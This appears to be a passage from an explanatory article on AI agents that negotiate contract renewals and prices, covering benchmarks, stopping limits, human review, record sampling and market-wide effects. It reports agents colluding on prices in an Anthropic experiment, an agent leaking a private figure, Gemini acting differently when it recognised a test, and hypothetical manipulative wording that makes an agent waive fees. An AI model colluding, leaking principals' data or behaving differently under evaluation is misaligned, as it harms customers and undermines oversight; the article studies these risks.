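Small losses add up when an agent makes repeated deals. In a version of the test with running costs and a cash balance, the five strongest models avoided bankruptcy in every session, while Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of four. In another version, GPT-4o-mini lost money on about a third of the deals it closed, which was not visible in its average profit margin.

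TERMS-Bench covers only price, and its best strategy is best only against this particular program. Models ranked much the same when the researchers used real Amazon price histories, but nobody has yet checked the ranking against negotiations with people's money. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) covers other terms, such as lease length or the right to return goods. Agents in its AgenticPay tests mostly reached agreement, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.3 out of 100, largely because agents missed trades that would have helped both sides. Scores fell by an average of 5.7 points when there were more buyers and sellers.

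A provider can't calculate its share of the surplus in real renewals because it doesn't know what each customer would have paid. But it can track how often its agent settles exactly at the floor, how often the agent reveals a private figure, and whether the agent's summaries match the signed terms. The MACH Alliance turned the check for private figures into a test that new software must pass before release. The test compares numbers rather than text because the agent once leaked a figure by writing it as "9.168k".

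### When to stop and whom to call

Deadlock was a persistent problem in those bargaining experiments, so both sides need a limit on rounds or time that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. For a renewal, the limit could be 12 rounds or 24 hours, and the negotiation should end at least a week before the contract does so that the customer has time to switch. When an agent reaches the limit, it should send the last two offers to a person. It should never accept automatically, because a counterpart that learned of such a rule would wait for the last round.

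Tian Pan suggests also checking whether the range of possible outcomes is shrinking. In the broadband renewal, the two sides were $32 apart after their opening offers, then $16, then $4.50. If the gap has stayed the same for three rounds, more messages probably won't help, however cooperative they sound. If the two sides dispute a fact, such as whether an outage happened, software can check whether either has supplied new evidence.

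Other triggers depend on what the agents are discussing. Pan would let agents settle small, reversible matters, such as a shipping refund, and draft larger changes for a person to approve. Agents would not negotiate at all over deleting data, security breaches or allegations of harm. A fixed list of forbidden subjects is easier to defend against manipulation than a judgement made in each conversation.

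When one side's agent hands a negotiation to a person, the other side has to bring in a person too. If only the provider's agent calls for help, the provider's employee ends up arguing with software. Pan notes that no current protocol lets one agent tell another that it is calling a person and that the other should do the same. Two businesses can write this into their contract, with a named contact on each side and a promise of human review after an agreed number of messages. A consumer can give a phone number on the screen where she authorises her agent. Some agent makers also supply the person, such as Wajo, which keeps staff on call to take over when its agent gets stuck, according to CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*.

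From 1 January 2027, a customer in California can demand a human service agent, and the company must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a conversation within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). Companies will have to decide what to do when a customer's AI agent makes the demand. An agent that asks for a person at the start of every conversation would quickly use up the staff's time, so a company might reasonably call the customer directly instead.

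The triggers for human review must also suit the number of reviewers available. In the MACH Alliance's trial, any order above $9,100 needed approval, and between 53% and 64% of the runs with language models paused for approval. If a provider handled 10,000 renewals a month and stopped 53% of them for a six-minute review, the reviews would take 530 hours a month, compared with 50 hours if it stopped 5%. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it, because tired reviewers approve everything. They also suggest planting known bad deals in the queue. If a reviewer approves eight of 20 planted deals, the company knows its human check catches only about 60% of such errors.

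Each agent should have a named owner who can stop it. The MACH Alliance's buyer agent had a switch that ended every live negotiation and cancelled permission to pay for anything not yet agreed. A customer needs the same switch for her own agent, and she should be able to use it from her phone.

### Records and sampling

A useful record contains every offer with its full terms and time, the limits that applied then, any tool results, and the versions of the model and its instructions. It should also contain the agent's stated reasons, though Reid and colleagues warn that these don't always match what drove the decision. Each side should keep and sign its own record. If each entry includes a hash of the previous one, nobody can later change an entry without breaking the chain of hashes. Both records need the same reference number, or an investigator may be unable to match them. The records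 should include failed negotiations too, because deadlocks and wrongful refusals appear only in those. Neither side should share its full record with the other, because the records include limits such as the customer's $65 ceiling.

Nobody can read all of these records, but a random sample can reveal a common fault. Suppose that the provider's agent misstates the exit fee in 1% of 10,000 negotiations, or 100 of them. The chance that a randomly chosen negotiation is free of the fault is 0.99, so the chance that *n* of them are all free of it is about 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty case, the provider needs

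0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The provider must therefore read 294 negotiations, or 299 if the same negotiation could be drawn twice. Checking for a fault that occurs in one negotiation in 1,000 would take a sample of about 2,600.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault. A reviewer who catches only 60% of faulty cases has to read about 500 negotiations to get the same 95% chance. A clean sample of 299 makes a fault rate of 1% or more unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a lower one.

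Random sampling works badly when one rare counterpart triggers the fault. For example, a little-known shopping agent might use wording that always gets the provider's agent to waive the $240 exit fee, but account for only five of the 10,000 negotiations. A random sample of 300 would have about a 14% chance of including any of those five, so the provider would probably miss the problem. The wording may then spread to thousands of other agents before the next sample.

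The provider can reduce this risk by using credentials to sort negotiations by the agent's operator and reading the first few with each new operator. Software can also check all 10,000 records for simple things, such as waived fees, prices at the floor and unusually long conversations. People can then spend their time on what software can't check reliably, such as whether the agent misled someone. A customer can see only her own negotiation, so the maker of her agent has to sample negotiations across its users, with their permission.

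### Faults that appear only in the totals

Some failures would go unnoticed even if someone read every conversation carefully. If thousands of agents claim the same $5 outage credit under an ambiguous clause, each payment may look reasonable on its own. Birnbaum advises companies to track how often customers' agents appear, what they ask for and how often they succeed. A provider could count the payments made under each clause every day and compare them with its network log. If claims rise from 40 to 900 on a day without outages, someone should reread the clause.

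Too many requests can cause trouble even when nobody is asking for money. Avaya's *The Customer Agent Stampede* gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 agents each check on a delayed delivery six times in an hour, producing 60,000 requests about 10,000 parcels. Avaya, which sells contact-centre software, acknowledges that nobody knows how often such surges happen. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents sharing a system with limited capacity wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A company can discourage repeated requests by telling agents when to expect the next update, and developers can make their agents wait longer, by a random amount, after each failed attempt.

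Agents that share a model also share its mistakes, and even different models often make the same ones. A study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which Reid and colleagues cite, found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using one model to check another's negotiations is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems. Reid and colleagues also describe what could happen if many customers' agents reacted alike to prices. If one provider cut its price slightly, most of the agents would switch to it at once. When it raised the price to cope with the demand, they would all move to the next provider. Demand would shift abruptly between providers even though each agent had done its job well.

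Sellers' agents can also stop competing. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. In the simplest version of the theory, two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost, because each gains by slightly undercutting the other. Anthropic gave three to eight agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit.

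When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents could still see each other's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny.

Sellers can reach this result without communicating if they meet repeatedly. Suppose four sellers with a cost of $10 all charge $15 and share 100 customers equally, so each earns $125 a round. A seller that cuts its price to $14 wins every customer and earns $400, a gain of $275. If the others respond by cutting to $11 and it has to follow, each earns $25 a round from then on, which is $100 less than before. After three such rounds the seller has lost more than it gained, so a seller that looks ahead keeps its price at $15.

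Matching prices don't prove collusion, since identical sellers in fierce competition would also charge the same price, close to cost. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion but doesn't report how far above cost the prices settled, so the experiment can't show how much customers would lose. The evidence of harm is stronger for older pricing software, which didn't use language models. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competing stations after the stations adopted such software.

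If every provider's agent settles on $62, the broadband customer gains little by threatening to switch. Individual haggling offers some protection against this, because a provider can't easily match a discount it can't see. But customers' agents weaken that protection when they show each provider its rivals' latest offers, which reveal who has cut prices.

A provider can forbid its agent to contact competitors' agents, and it can test the agent in a market full of copies of itself to see whether prices stay well above cost. But it has little reason to test thoroughly, because it profits from high prices. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to monitor prices across all sellers and suspend agents whose prices rise together. Regulators could do the same where there is no marketplace. They will find matched prices harder to challenge than the private messages in Anthropic's game,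 because competition law mainly prohibits agreements.

Simulated markets can show that such behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it will be. Anthropic's sellers had identical costs, while real providers differ in costs and service, and new ones can enter the market. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Gemini did during the train refund experiment. A provider also can't include its competitors' real agents, or most of its customers' agents, in its own simulation. Reid and colleagues suggest shared sites where companies can test their agents together.

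Until those exist, a provider can learn more from a cautious launch, giving its new agent 500 randomly chosen renewals and leaving the rest to its existing process. If prices vary by about $4, the average for those 500 is accurate to within roughly $0.35. The provider would then notice if the agent was giving away a dollar a month, even if every conversation looked normal. It should also keep a small comparison group after the launch, because customers will switch to newer agents and the old test results will no longer apply.
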